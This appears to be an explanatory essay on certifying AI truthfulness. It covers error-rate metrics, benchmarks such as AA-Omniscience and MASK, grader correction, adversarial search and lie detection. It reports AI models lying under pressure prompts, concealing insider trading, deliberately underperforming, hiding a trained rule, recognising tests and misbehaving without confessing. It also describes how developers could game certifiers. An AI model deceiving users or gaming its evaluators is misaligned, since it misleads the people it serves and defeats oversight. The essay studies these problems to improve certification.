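Suppose 90% of patients' questions to an insurer's assistant are routine, and it answers 0.1% of them falsely. The other 10% are about exclusions from the policy, and it answers 3% of those falsely. Its overall rate of false answers in use is (0.9 × 0.1%) + (0.1 × 3%) = 0.39%. A test with equal numbers of each type would give 1.55%, and one with 99% routine questions would give 0.13%. Each figure is correct for its mix of questions, so a developer who chooses the mix can largely determine the result. A certifier can prevent this by measuring the rate for each type separately and weighting the rates by how often patients ask each type.

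The certifier must also decide whether to count falsehoods per claim, per answer or per conversation. If the assistant makes five claims about a patient's cover and one is false, its per-claim rate is 20%. The developer could train it to add 95 obvious truths, such as that surgeons perform operations. The rate would then fall to 1%, but the patient would be just as misinformed.

Counting false answers instead of false claims makes this padding useless, but an answer with ten falsehoods then counts the same as an answer with one. The developer could also split each reply into several short messages, most of them harmless. Counting by conversation prevents this, but once a system has stated one falsehood in a conversation, further falsehoods don't worsen its score. Evans and colleagues suggest combining several measures, since a trick that improves one often leaves another unchanged.

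OpenAI has dealt with a similar problem in HealthBench, a test in which longer answers have more chances to earn points because graders award them for items that a good answer to a health question should include. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on the company's flagship model, HealthBench scores therefore lose 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. A certifier could deal with padding more directly by counting only claims that help answer the question.

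### Refusals

A certifier that counts only falsehoods would give a perfect score to a system that refuses every question. Counting only correct answers rewards guessing, because a guess might be right and a wrong answer carries no penalty. Futurism's *Lie With A Smile* quotes a September 2025 post in which OpenAI blamed the persistence of hallucinations partly on tests that encourage guessing.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that measures accuracy and refusals separately. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, owns the benchmark and says that a language model wrote the original version's 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources. The questions covered six fields, including health and law. A correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and a refusal scores zero. The company scales the total to run from −100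 to 100.

The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it refused. According to Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate in June 2026, at 1%. This very small model presumably got that result by declining to answer most of what it didn't know.

The points system also determines when a guess is worthwhile. If a wrong answer loses one point, a system gains on average by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure. If a wrong answer loses w points, it should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds w ÷ (1 + w). A certifier that wants systems to be at least 90% sure before they answer without a caveat should therefore deduct nine points for each wrong answer.

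### Half-truths and flat falsehoods

A count of falsehoods treats a slight exaggeration like a complete invention. The obvious alternative is to average the accuracy scores that evaluators give to individual claims, but many half-truths can then outweigh a clear lie. Evans and colleagues suggest adjusting each score with the formula

severity = (1 − accuracy)^a

A clear truth has severity 0 and an obvious falsehood has severity 1. The certifier chooses the value of *a*, and higher values give more weight to the worst falsehoods.

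| Claims | Total severity when a = 1 | Total severity when a = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| One flat falsehood, accuracy 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ten half-truths, accuracy 0.5 | 5 | 0.625 |
| 1,000 claims, accuracy 0.9 | 100 | 0.1 |

When a is 1, the ten half-truths together count five times as much as the flat falsehood, but once a exceeds about 3.3, they count less. The bottom row gives a stronger reason to choose a high value of a. When a is 1, a system that makes 1,000 reasonable claims, each 90% likely to be true, does as badly as one that tells 100 outright lies.

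A high value of a also has drawbacks. A developer could replace outright falsehoods with claims that score 0.3, which mislead people nearly as well but have a severity of only 0.24 when a is 4. Small disagreements between evaluators also matter more. If one evaluator scores a claim 0.05 and another scores it 0.15, the severities are 0.95 and 0.85 when a is 1, but 0.81 and 0.52 when a is 4.

Some benchmarks fail any work that contains a serious error. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a legal test whose main measure gives no credit to work with a serious factual mistake, such as a made-up citation. This suits a court filing, where one invented case can ruin the whole document, but a certifier would learn little from it about a chatbot that makes many small errors.

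### How many answers a certifier needs

Suppose the standard allows a falsehood in at most one answer in 1,000. If a system's true rate is p, the chance that it gives n independent answers without a falsehood is (1 − p)^n. At a rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of no falsehoods in 3,000 answers is 0.999^3000, or about 5%. A certifier who finds no falsehoods in about 3,000 answers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000. The same conclusion requires about 4,750 answers if the certifier finds one falsehood, and about 6,300 if they find two.

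This test would often fail good systems. One with a true falsehood rate of 1 in 2,000, half the limit, would give 3,000 answers without a falsehood only 22% of the time. The certifier could instead grade 19,500 answers and allow up to 12 falsehoods. A system at the limit would still pass only about 5% of the time, but the better system would pass about 81% of the time. Small developers may not be able to afford such a large test.

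Retakes weaken the guarantee. If a developer submits a system with a falsehood rate of 1 in 1,000 to ten fresh tests, and the system has a 5% chance of passing each by luck, it has a 40% chance of passing at least once. The developer could get the same advantage by submitting ten slightly different versions. Certifiers should therefore publish failed attempts and require a larger sample after each one.

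The calculation also requires the answers to be independent. Full Fact's 22 questions, repeated daily for ten weeks, would have produced about 1,540 answers per chatbot. Repetition helps to catch answers that change from day to day, the problem described in Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, but it provides little information about how a chatbot would answer other questions. If the correlation between repeated answers to the same question were 0.5, an invented figure, the 1,540 answers would provide only as much information as about 43 independent ones. Claims within one answer also tend to be wrong together, so 3,000 claims taken from 400 answers provide less information than 3,000 independent claims would.

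### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

In a test this large, an AI grader normally does most of the checking. If the certifier knows how often the grader errs, it can correct the result:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

The catch rate is the share of falsehoods that the grader flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable claims that it flags by mistake. Suppose these are 90% and 2%, as for the checker described earlier. If 5% of a system's claims are false, the grader will flag 6.4% of all claims, and the formula gives (6.4 − 2) ÷ (90 − 2) = 5%. The next table shows what happens when the certifier is slightly wrong about the false-alarm rate.

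| True rate | Share flagged | Estimate if the certifier assumes 1.9% false alarms | Estimate at 2.0% | Estimate at 2.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.4% | 5.11% | 5.00% | 4.89% |
| 0.1% | 2.088% | 0.21% | 0.10% | −0.01% |

An error of a tenth of a percentage point in the false-alarm rate hardly matters for the less truthful system, but for the more truthful one it doubles the estimate or makes it negative, which is impossible. To measure a 2% false-alarm rate to within a tenth of a point, the certifier would have to run the grader on about 75,000 claims known to be acceptable. Even then, the correction would work only if the grader made the same mistakes on the new system's claims. It would fail if the developer had trained the system on falsehoods that the grader overlooks.

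A better method for truthful systems is to have people check everything the grader flags and a random sample of the rest. If 0.1% of 100,000 claims are false, the grader would flag 2,088 claims, and careful people would find 90 falsehoods among them. If they also check 3,000 of the 97,912 unflagged claims and find no falsehoods, they can be 95% confident that the grader missed fewer than about 98, which puts the true rate of falsehoods between 0.09% and 0.19%. This estimate is useful and takes about 5,000 human checks, but it does not show that the system meets a limit of 1 in 1,000.

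### What developers report

OpenAI has published error rates of roughly the kind a certifier would want. Its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* introduced the safety report on GPT-5.2 in December 2025. According to Aigazine, a technology site, OpenAI used thousands of prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations, and an AI grader with web access checked the answers. The grader found that 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were incorrect and that 5.8% of its answers contained at least one major error, so the rate depends heavily on whether errors are counted per claim or per answer. The figures for its predecessor, GPT-5.1 Thinking, were 1.5% and 8.8%.

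The accuracy of these rates depends on the accuracy of the grader. In its report on the original GPT-5, OpenAI said that people had agreed with its grader on 75% of the claims they checked. After inspecting the disagreements, the company concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the people did. This is plausible, since Huang and colleagues' specialists also missed many planted errors, but OpenAI was assessing its own grader.

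Disagreement on a quarter of claims is a serious problem when the measured rate of false claims is below 1%. If the grader for GPT-5.2 caught 80% of false claims and marked 0.5% of true ones as false, the real rate would be about 0.4%. If it caught only half of the false claims and marked no true ones as false, the real rate would be 1.6%.

OpenAI's later reports are less useful for certification. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, the company tested factual accuracy on past conversations in which users had reported an error. It measured how often the new model made any factual error and how often it repeated the reported one. Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures, but OpenAI warns that the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use because it selected conversations likely to produce hallucinations. OpenAI also tested GPT-5.6 on reported conversations,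 and its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has a section on them.

A test made up of questions that older models got wrong can make a new model look better than it is, because the new model could make just as many errors overall but on different questions. Such a test is good for checking whether a developer has fixed known faults, but it cannot establish how often the model states falsehoods overall.

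Some published figures give only a relative improvement, so readers can't tell how often either system states falsehoods. Claimer's *Public evidence library* records OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on prompts about medicine, law and finance. The rate could have fallen from 10% to 4.75% or from 0.1% to 0.0475%. Mint's *ChatGPT 6.2 Astra* reports another figure of this kind, a claim of 95% fewer material hallucinations per legal assignment than Claude Opus 5.5.

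The word "hallucination" can also mean different things. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a fall on an "internal hallucination benchmark" from 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 4.2% for the new model. The accompanying text suggests that this test measures false claims about the model's own capabilities, such as saying it can open a file when it can't. Comparing the 4.2% with GPT-5.2's 5.8% would therefore be a mistake.

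Developers' figures can also change after publication. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reports that OpenAI altered several results in this announcement after its release on 3 September. Later that month, the company corrected Astra's health scores in the system card because it had configured the test wrongly. A certifier should therefore run its own tests and record the exact settings so that others can repeat the tests.

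### What independent tests show

TruthfulQA, which Lin, Hilton and Evans published in 2021, was an early attempt to measure truthfulness across many subjects. Its 817 questions, such as whether breaking a mirror brings bad luck, invited answers based on common misconceptions. The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people, and larger models generally did worse. The benchmark is now mainly of historical interest because its questions and answers have been public for years, and newer models may have learned them in training.

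AA-Omniscience is more useful for comparing current models. When it appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first, with 54. Models have probably improved more than these scores suggest, because the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' results.

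The published figures also let readers calculate how often each model was wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 22% incorrectly. A similar calculation for Gemini 4 Carbon uses its hallucination rate of 11%.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Net score | 46 | 54 |
| Correct | 68% | about 59% |
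| Incorrect | about 22% | about 5% |
| Refused or only partly answered | about 10% | about 37% |
| Net score if a wrong answer cost nine points | about −130 | about 17 |

Fable answered more questions correctly but stated nearly five times as many falsehoods. Carbon would clearly do better under a truthfulness standard, and the gap is much larger with the nine-point penalty than in the published scores. Gemini 4 Argon, another Google model, had an even lower hallucination rate of 4%. But its net score was outside the top three, so it answered at most about half of the questions correctly.

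Carbon scored 54, but it lost most of the missing points by declining to answer and was wrong on only about one question in 20. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) takes the score as a sign that even the best models are far from reliable at recalling facts, which is true of how much they know rather than how often they are wrong. The questions also test recall of difficult, specialised subjects. An insurer's assistant mostly reads documents it already has, so its error rate could be much higher or lower.

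Older results show how caution can hide errors. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, calls the model well calibrated because, on factual questions in several languages, it said it was unsure 55.2% of the time and was wrong only 12.1% of the time. If the remaining 32.7% of its responses were correct, it was wrong on 27% of the questions it chose to answer.

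### Calibration

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the statements it rates 80% likely are true. To test this, a certifier groups statements by the confidence the system expressed and counts how many in each group were true. If an assistant expressed 95% confidence in each of 400 statements and 340 were true, it was right 85% of the time, give or take 3.5 points, and was clearly overconfident. When a system uses words such as "probably", the certifier must first find out what probability listeners take them to mean.

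None of the late-2026 results described above compares a model's stated probabilities with how often it was right. Artificial Analysis records whether a model answered, but a model can refuse sensibly and still be overconfident when it does answer.

Good calibration also doesn't guarantee truthfulness. Evans and colleagues describe a system that assigns a 90% probability to each of ten statements, knowing that nine are true and one is false. It is perfectly calibrated, since nine of the ten are true, but it slightly misleads people about the nine and badly misleads them about the tenth. If it chose the false statement to serve some purpose, it would be lying deliberately while remaining perfectly calibrated. Certifiers therefore have to measure the rate of negligent falsehoods as well as calibration.

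### Test questions and real use

A rate of false statements measured on test questions applies to customers only if they ask similar questions. Benchmark questions are usually short and clear, and have one correct answer. A customer may describe the wrong operation, leave out the name of the policy and mention an important fact only in the fifth message. The assistant's replies also affect what the customer asks next, so a fixed list of questions can't reproduce the conversation.

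Certifiers could pay people to act as customers. Evans and colleagues think this might work for a structured task such as customer service, but would be difficult for general conversation, which can cover any topic. Simulated customers are cheaper, but a system may respond differently to them than to people.

After release, the certifier can check its estimate against real conversations. Evans and colleagues suggest searching the first few hundred for falsehoods, with the users' consent, even if nobody has complained. If the certifier finds none in 300 conversations, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all conversations contain a falsehood. This sample is too small to confirm a rate of 1 in 1,000, but it would quickly reveal a system that was much worse in use than in the test. If the test predicted 0.1% and the true rate was 3%, about nine of the 300 conversations would contain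 a falsehood, and the certifier would almost certainly find at least one.

Users who agree to share their conversations may not be typical. People with embarrassing illnesses or serious debts may refuse, and false answers could do them great harm. The certifier could partly correct for this by asking all users to report only the general subject of their conversation, then giving more weight to subjects that are underrepresented in the sample.

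The certifier can also improve the next test by asking the new version questions from real conversations with the old one. Customers will probably ask a slightly updated assistant much the same things as before. The earlier questions are less useful after a major update, because people start asking for things the old system could not do.

### Optimising for the assessor

Collman's more basic objection to all these measurements is that a certifier can't observe truth directly, and can measure only how often a system says things its assessors recognise as false. He calls a system that does well on this measure credible, and reserves "truthful" for one that states only truths. Developers who want a certificate will look for the easiest way to appear credible, which may not be to make their systems more truthful.

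Assessors' mistakes matter more as the standard becomes stricter. Suppose assessors have the wrong answer to 1% of their 10,000 test questions. A system that always told the truth would seem to make 100 false statements and would fail a limit of 1 in 1,000. A system that had learned to predict the assessors' beliefs would pass with no apparent errors. The truthful system could avoid failing by noting that most experts disagree with it, as Evans and colleagues would allow, but only if it knew which questions the assessors had wrong.

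Hidden test questions prevent a simpler kind of cheating, in which developers train a system on the answers. Artificial Analysis keeps some of its questions private. Across 86 models, it found a correlation of 0.991 between results on the public and private questions, with an average gap of 0.2 points, so developers do not seem to have gained much by training on the public ones. But if the certifier sends hidden questions to a model on the developer's own servers, the developer can record them, so each round of testing needs new ones.

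Hiding the questions does not correct for errors in the assessors' beliefs. A system that has learned what assessors tend to believe will do well on unseen questions if similar assessors mark the answers. Hiding the questions also does not help if a system can tell that it is being tested. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's blog review of the system card for OpenAI's November 2026 models, notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor.

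Re-evaluation can correct some of the assessors' mistakes. If the certifier keeps every answer, it can grade them again when new evidence appears or better graders become available, and withdraw the certificate if the system was less truthful than it seemed. A developer who expects this has less reason to exploit assessors' current misconceptions, because a falsehood that assessors accept today may be obvious in three years. The threat is weak if the developer will have replaced the system by then, unless a bad result also counts against its newer products.

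Certifiers also need to test each new version. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos* (2026) reports that the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model. A certificate based on the 7 October version would have been out of date after 22 days. OpenAI disclosed the decline but showed the error rates only in a chart, without exact figures.

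Repeated testing would catch a decline like this because assessors could already recognise the errors. It would not expose a misconception that the assessors still shared, so each new version could repeat it and pass.

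## Testing for severe falsehoods and deliberate deception

Suppose an insurer's assistant holds a million conversations a year and states a falsehood in only 50 of them, or one in every 20,000. Each time, it tells a patient that their policy doesn't cover an $80,000 operation when it does. If the patients accept this, the insurer saves $4 million. The 19,500-answer test described earlier allows up to 12 falsehoods, and a certifier would expect to see about one of these denials, so the assistant would pass easily. Another assistant that makes 500 random mistakes a year about office opening hours has ten times the falsehood rate but does far less damage.

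Evans and colleagues compare a system whose rare falsehoods are severe to a person who is scrupulously accurate, in order to win trust, except for one high-stakes lie. They want certifiers to assess whether systems are "robustly truthful", which also requires them to avoid severe falsehoods even when someone is trying to provoke them or when a falsehood would be advantageous.

They define an AI lie as a falsehood selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no regard for whether it is true. This definition does not require an intention to deceive. A more precise version in a footnote considers many slightly different situations. If the system is lying, what it states across them will depend strongly on what benefits the speaker and hardly at all on the facts.

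A certifier could turn this into an experiment by giving the assistant matched cases that differ only in what the policy covers and what the operation costs. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| | Cheap operation | Expensive operation |
|---|---|---|
| Policy covers it | 2% of patients denied | 40% of patients denied |
| Policy excludes it | 98% denied | 99% denied |

An assistant that merely misread policies would make about as many false denials in one column as in the other. Here the number of false denials depends on the price of the operation, which has no bearing on whether a denial is true. The certifier must change only the price, because expensive operations often have more complicated clauses, which could cause more misreadings. The experiment can detect only the motives the certifier thought to test.

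### Searching for the worst answers

In an adversarial search, the certifier tries to find the questions that produce the most severe falsehoods. Software asks the system a set of starting questions, grades the answers, keeps the questions that led to the worst ones, and varies their wording or circumstances for the next round. Evans and colleagues suggest that people and tools for inspecting the system's internal workings could help. The search produces a list of bad answers and the questions that led to them, which a developer can use to fix the system.

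Because severe falsehoods are rare, most of the answers on the list may be the grader's false alarms, so people have to check it.

An empty list is harder to interpret, because the number of possible conversations is practically unlimited and the search may have missed the important ones. Evans and colleagues doubt that certifiers could demand a system with no negligent falsehoods, because systems built like today's probably behave erratically on some inputs. The resulting falsehoods would count as negligent because other systems would easily detect them, even though each of those systems would fail on different inputs.

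A certifier could restrict the search to inputs customers might plausibly write. A falsehood that appears only after a page of random symbols matters less than one that appears when a patient mentions a rare disease.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

The search shows that a bad answer is possible but not how often customers will receive it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to estimate that frequency from a small sample, even if the bad answer never appears in the sample.

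A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so every question has some probability of producing a given bad answer. A question with a probability of 1 in 10,000 will look safe if asked only once. The researchers estimate this probability for each question in the sample, then look at how the highest values rise as the sample grows. They give each question a score of −log(−log p), where p is its probability. Among the highest scores, plotting the score against the logarithm of the share of questions that score at least as high gives roughly a straight line. Extending the line forecasts the highest probabilities in a larger set of questions.

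Suppose a certifier measures the chance of a false denial for 1,000 questions. The top 1% each have a chance of at least 1 in 10,000 (10^4), and the worst has a chance of 1 in 1,000 (10^3). The exponent falls by a quarter, from 4 to 3, as the share of questions falls tenfold. If the straight-line trend continues, the exponent falls by another quarter with each further tenfold drop in the share.

| Share of questions this bad or worse | Chance of a false denial | Basis |
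|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 178 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 49 | Forecast |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 18 | Forecast |

A certifier who asked each of the 1,000 questions once would almost certainly have seen no false denial. The forecast suggests that a million customers' questions will include one that has about a 5% chance of producing a false denial each time it is asked.

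Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts in cases where every question in the sample was below a chosen level of risk but some later questions were above it. They could predict how common the riskier questions would be. They often used the probabilities of a few informative keywords, because the probability of any complete answer is tiny.

A log-normal curve, a common alternative, moderately underestimated the most extreme risks and so severely underestimated how often the risky questions would occur. A certifier who chose the wrong curve could therefore approve a dangerous system even if the measurements were careful.

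*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also combines estimates for individual questions with extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. If F is the share of questions whose risk is at or below some level, the chance that at least one of n new questions exceeds that level is 1 − F^n. In the example, one question in a million has a risk of at least 1 in 18, so a service that answers 100,000 questions a day has about a 10% chance of receiving such a question on any given day and a 63% chance over ten days.

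These forecasts assume that customers will ask the same mix of questions as the certifier did. They also assume that the risk rises smoothly, so that moderately risky questions in the sample are a sign of worse ones outside it. This is plausible for many accidental failures but less so for selective lies, so forecasting is better suited to rare mistakes. If an assistant misleads only patients with one rare disease, for example, and the sample includes none of them, there may be no warning.

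### Questioning the system about its answers

A user or certifier who doubts an answer can ask the system more questions. Evans and colleagues suggest asking whether a day of independent research would significantly change the user's mind, or whether a knowledgeable third party would consider the conversation misleading. They imagine a firm of auditors with a public record of such judgements, so that a user or certifier could ask the system to predict the auditors' verdict. Others could then check that prediction.

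Follow-up questions can also expose ordinary mistakes. If an assistant wrongly denies cover in 5% of cases, and its answer to each of three follow-up questions has an independent 30% chance of repeating the error, all three answers will support the false one in about 0.14% of cases (0.05 × 0.3³). But the errors are often not independent. An assistant with last year's policy in its files will give the same wrong answer every time.

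A deceptive system might also answer the follow-up questions falsely. Evans and colleagues hope this would be easier to prevent than every initial mistake. They propose a weaker guarantee that might hold even in the worst case, under which a system may make mistakes but must never lie to defend one. If the assistant wrongly denies cover and the patient quotes the relevant clause, the assistant should admit the error. It should also give its best answers to related questions, even when they contradict its first answer.

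A certifier could collect a system's false answers, have software ask follow-up questions about each one, and record how often the system corrects itself or adds more falsehoods. The more accurate the system is, the more answers the certifier has to check. If an assistant states one falsehood in 1,000 answers, the certifier needs about 300,000 ordinary answers to collect 300 falsehoods. An adversarial search could find falsehoods faster, but the assistant might defend those unusual mistakes more or less often than typical ones.

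Customers can do some of this questioning themselves, but only if they already suspect something. Evans and colleagues point out that a conversational system could lie to people who know least about a subject and tell experts the truth. A certifier should therefore have its testers pose as customers with different levels of knowledge.

### Checking what training rewarded

Another approach is to look for the causes of lying. Developers often train a system by scoring its answers and adjusting it to produce more answers that score well. Evans and colleagues suggest that certifiers examine whether this process could give the system an incentive to lie.

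The certifier would need the scoring rules, the instructions given to human raters, and samples of the training data. The scoring may reward falsehoods indirectly. For example, if patients end a conversation sooner after a denial, a reward for short conversations also rewards false denials. The certifier could check for this by writing pairs of answers, one true and one false, and running both through the developer's scoring system. If the false answer scores higher in 80 of 1,000 pairs, the developer can use those 80 to see what to fix, and the certifier can use their subjects in its adversarial search.

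This inspection can also expose an incentive to believe a convenient falsehood, which honesty tests miss. Even if the AI believes the falsehood, the scoring system still favours the false answer.

A clean result is weaker evidence, because a system can learn falsehoods from the text it was first trained on or respond to rewards in ways nobody predicted. The certifier also depends on the developer to disclose every stage of training.

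### Separating lies from mistakes

Honesty tests compare what a system states with what it appears to believe. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) introduced a widely used one, Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge (MASK). It has 1,500 examples, of which 1,000 are public.

Each example concerns a factual claim with a known answer, such as whether the American poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The researchers give the model a human-written "pressure prompt" that gives it a reason to state something false. In separate conversations, they ask about the same claim three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no claims, they also ask two related questions. If the neutral answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief. Another language model works out which answer each response amounts to, and a program compares the answers.

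For an insurance policy that does cover an operation, the possible results are:

| Neutral answer | Answer under pressure | MASK result |
|---|---|---|
| Covered | Covered | Honest, with an accurate belief |
| Covered | Not covered | Lie |
| Not covered | Not covered | Honest, with an inaccurate belief |
| Not covered | Covered | Lie, although the statement is true |
| Inconsistent | Any answer | No belief, so not counted as a lie |

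The researchers avoided prompts that might legitimately change the model's mind, such as a claim that new evidence had appeared. They also excluded obvious fiction, disputed questions and lies by omission. Scale Labs' *MASK*, a leaderboard run by one of the benchmark's creators, gives the mix of examples in the private set of 500:

| Type of pressure | Share |
|---|---|
| The model privately receives facts and a reason to tell the user otherwise | 27% |
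| A situation encourages it to deny a well-known fact | 20.6% |
| It must continue a draft that contains falsehoods | 20.6% |
| Someone asks it to write disinformation | 12.4% |
| It must confirm or correct a falsehood it has already stated | 11% |
| It has a reason to invent or alter statistics | 8.4% |

The insurer's assistant fits the largest group, since it has the policy and the insurer may prefer a denial. The group about earlier falsehoods comes close to testing the weaker guarantee that a system won't lie to defend a mistake. Averaged across the models Ren and colleagues tested, none of the six types accounted for a disproportionate share of lies or honest answers, so models in early 2025 did not reliably meet that guarantee.

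The team tested 30 models and listed exact lying rates for ten. Among those ten, the share of examples in which the model lied ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs, with a rank correlation of 0.87 across 27 models, but tended to be less honest, with a correlation of −0.60. The negative correlation may reflect differences in how companies trained their models, so the safer conclusion is that more computing power did not by itself make models honest.

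Newer models have done much better. Scores on Scale Labs' leaderboard, which show the percentage of examples without a lie, range from about 42 to 96. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95.3 when it reasoned before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 82.1 with reasoning and 72.3 without it. *Honesty & Hallucinations* gives a score of 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, the same as the best earlier Claude models.

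The improvement isn't universal. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a preview of one researcher's results, reports that most of seven new models continued the old pattern of high accuracy without greater honesty, but two were both highly accurate and much more honest than the trend predicted. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* reports a similar contrast on broader measures. Gemini 3 Pro led on nearly all general capability tests but trailed other leading models in safety, where Claude Opus 4.5 came first.

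A score of 95 can also overstate a model's honesty, because evasive answers and cases where the model has no belief count as "not lying". Scale Labs reports that these make up about 25–35% of responses. If a model lies in 5% of examples and is evasive or has no belief in another 30%, it lies in about 7% of the cases where it has a belief and takes a position. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the original study, the equivalent figure was at least 37%, because no model was clearly honest in more than 46% of examples.

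The test may also have become easier, because people wrote its pressure prompts to make seven particular models lie, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models may resist those prompts but lie in response to others. The automated scoring matched human labels on only 86.4% of the 150 examples checked. If a model's measured lying rate is 5%, scoring errors could account for much of that rate or hide a higher one.

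In some of the cases that MASK counts as lying, the system is also following instructions. About half of the disinformation prompts directly ask for a false position, as do 15–25% of the prompts in the other groups. A system that writes a false press release on request might not deceive the person who asked for it. Under the standard proposed by Evans and colleagues, the deployer might be responsible for that falsehood, but lies that an assistant told patients unprompted would suggest a fault in its development.

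The deployer's instructions can also make a system more honest. When Ren and colleagues told two older Llama models to be honest and truthful, the models' honesty scores rose by 12.2 and 8.8 points. A certifier should therefore test a system with the instructions it will have when deployed.

Outside evaluators can repeat the public part of the test with Inspect Evals' *MASK*, which uses about nine model calls for each of the 1,000 examples. A user discovered that this version was judging beliefs more strictly than the original, and the developers corrected it. Because small differences in software can matter, a certifier needs to record which version produced a score.

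### Detecting lies

MASK can identify a lie only when the evaluators can ask the same question without pressure and already know what a change in the answer would mean. A lie detector would be more useful if it could classify a single statement in an ordinary conversation.

One type of detector reads activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Researchers record these numbers while the model gives honest answers and while it gives dishonest ones, then find the weighted sum that best separates the two groups. They compute the same sum for each new statement and flag the statement as a suspected lie if the result is above a threshold.

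In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained deception detectors on simple examples, then applied them to cases where a Llama model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a test. When set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations, the detectors caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses. The researchers still considered them too weak to be a robust defence. If one answer in 10,000 were a lie, fewer than 1 in 100 flagged answers would be lies.

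A certifier could nevertheless use such a detector to choose which answers people should check, if it worked as well on the new system.

The other type of detector uses only the system's later answers. Ren and colleagues tried a simple version with GPT-4o. After it had answered under pressure, they asked it a question designed to remove the pressure, such as by taking it out of its assigned role, and had it report whether it had lied. Its reports agreed with the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of cases where those labels were clearly "honest" or "lie". This supports using follow-up questions, at least for a system that has no reason to keep up the deception.

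Pacchiardi and colleagues used a less direct method in 2023. They asked the AI system a fixed set of yes-or-no questions unrelated to the suspected lie, and trained a simple statistical model to recognise the pattern of answers that tended to follow lies.

Detectors do less well when tested on a wider range of lies. *Liars' Bench* (2025) contains 72,863 honest and dishonest responses from four openly published models. The detection methods tested on it consistently missed certain types of lie, especially when a reader could not tell from the conversation alone whether the model had lied, which is when a certifier would most need a detector.

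*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite of dishonest models* (Anthropic, 2025) compared methods in five settings. In one, Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave wrong answers to multiple-choice questions when the prompt implied that the user wanted to misuse the information. In another, researchers had trained a model to follow a hidden rule and deny doing so. The methods could not use examples of the particular lie they had to detect, which is realistic because a certifier won't have examples of a lie nobody has found yet.

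These settings also show why detectors are hard to evaluate. When researchers train a model to hide a rule, they know what it is hiding, but its lies may look different inside the model from lies that arise by accident in ordinary training. When a commercial model gives a wrong answer to a suspicious question, the lie is more natural, but researchers must establish that the model "knew" the right answer in that context. The model might have lost track of the answer or be playing a role. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argued in 2025 that researchers lack enough examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Without such examples, nobody can establish a detector's error rate, so a certifier cannot tell how far to trust a test that finds no deception.

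### Training systems to confess

Developers can also train a system to report its own faults. In work published in December 2025, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to produce a "confession" on request after its main answer, stating whether it had followed its instructions. The confession was rewarded only for honesty, and this reward did not affect the reward for the main answer, so admitting to cheating did not reduce the model's reward.

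OpenAI tested the model in situations designed to provoke faults such as hallucination and covert rule-breaking. On average, it misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of cases. Training made its confessions only modestly more honest, because the model already confessed often.

The 4.4% is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. If the model misbehaved in 20% of cases, for example, it hid about 22% of its misbehaviour. A certifier would want to know the share of misbehaviour that was hidden, to judge how far to trust a system that reports no fault.

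Confessions could reduce the work of follow-up questioning. A certifier could request one after every test answer and send the admitted falsehoods straight to human checkers. It would still need to check a random sample of the other answers and confirm that the version released to customers confesses as readily as the version it tested.

### What passing the tests can establish

None of these honesty methods can catch an assistant that wrongly believes a policy excludes an operation. MASK would record its denials as honest, a perfect lie detector would find no lie, and the assistant would have nothing to confess.

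MASK's separate accuracy score can reveal false beliefs, but it covers only the facts chosen for the benchmark. A certifier therefore still has to measure truthfulness directly in the subject the system will be used for.

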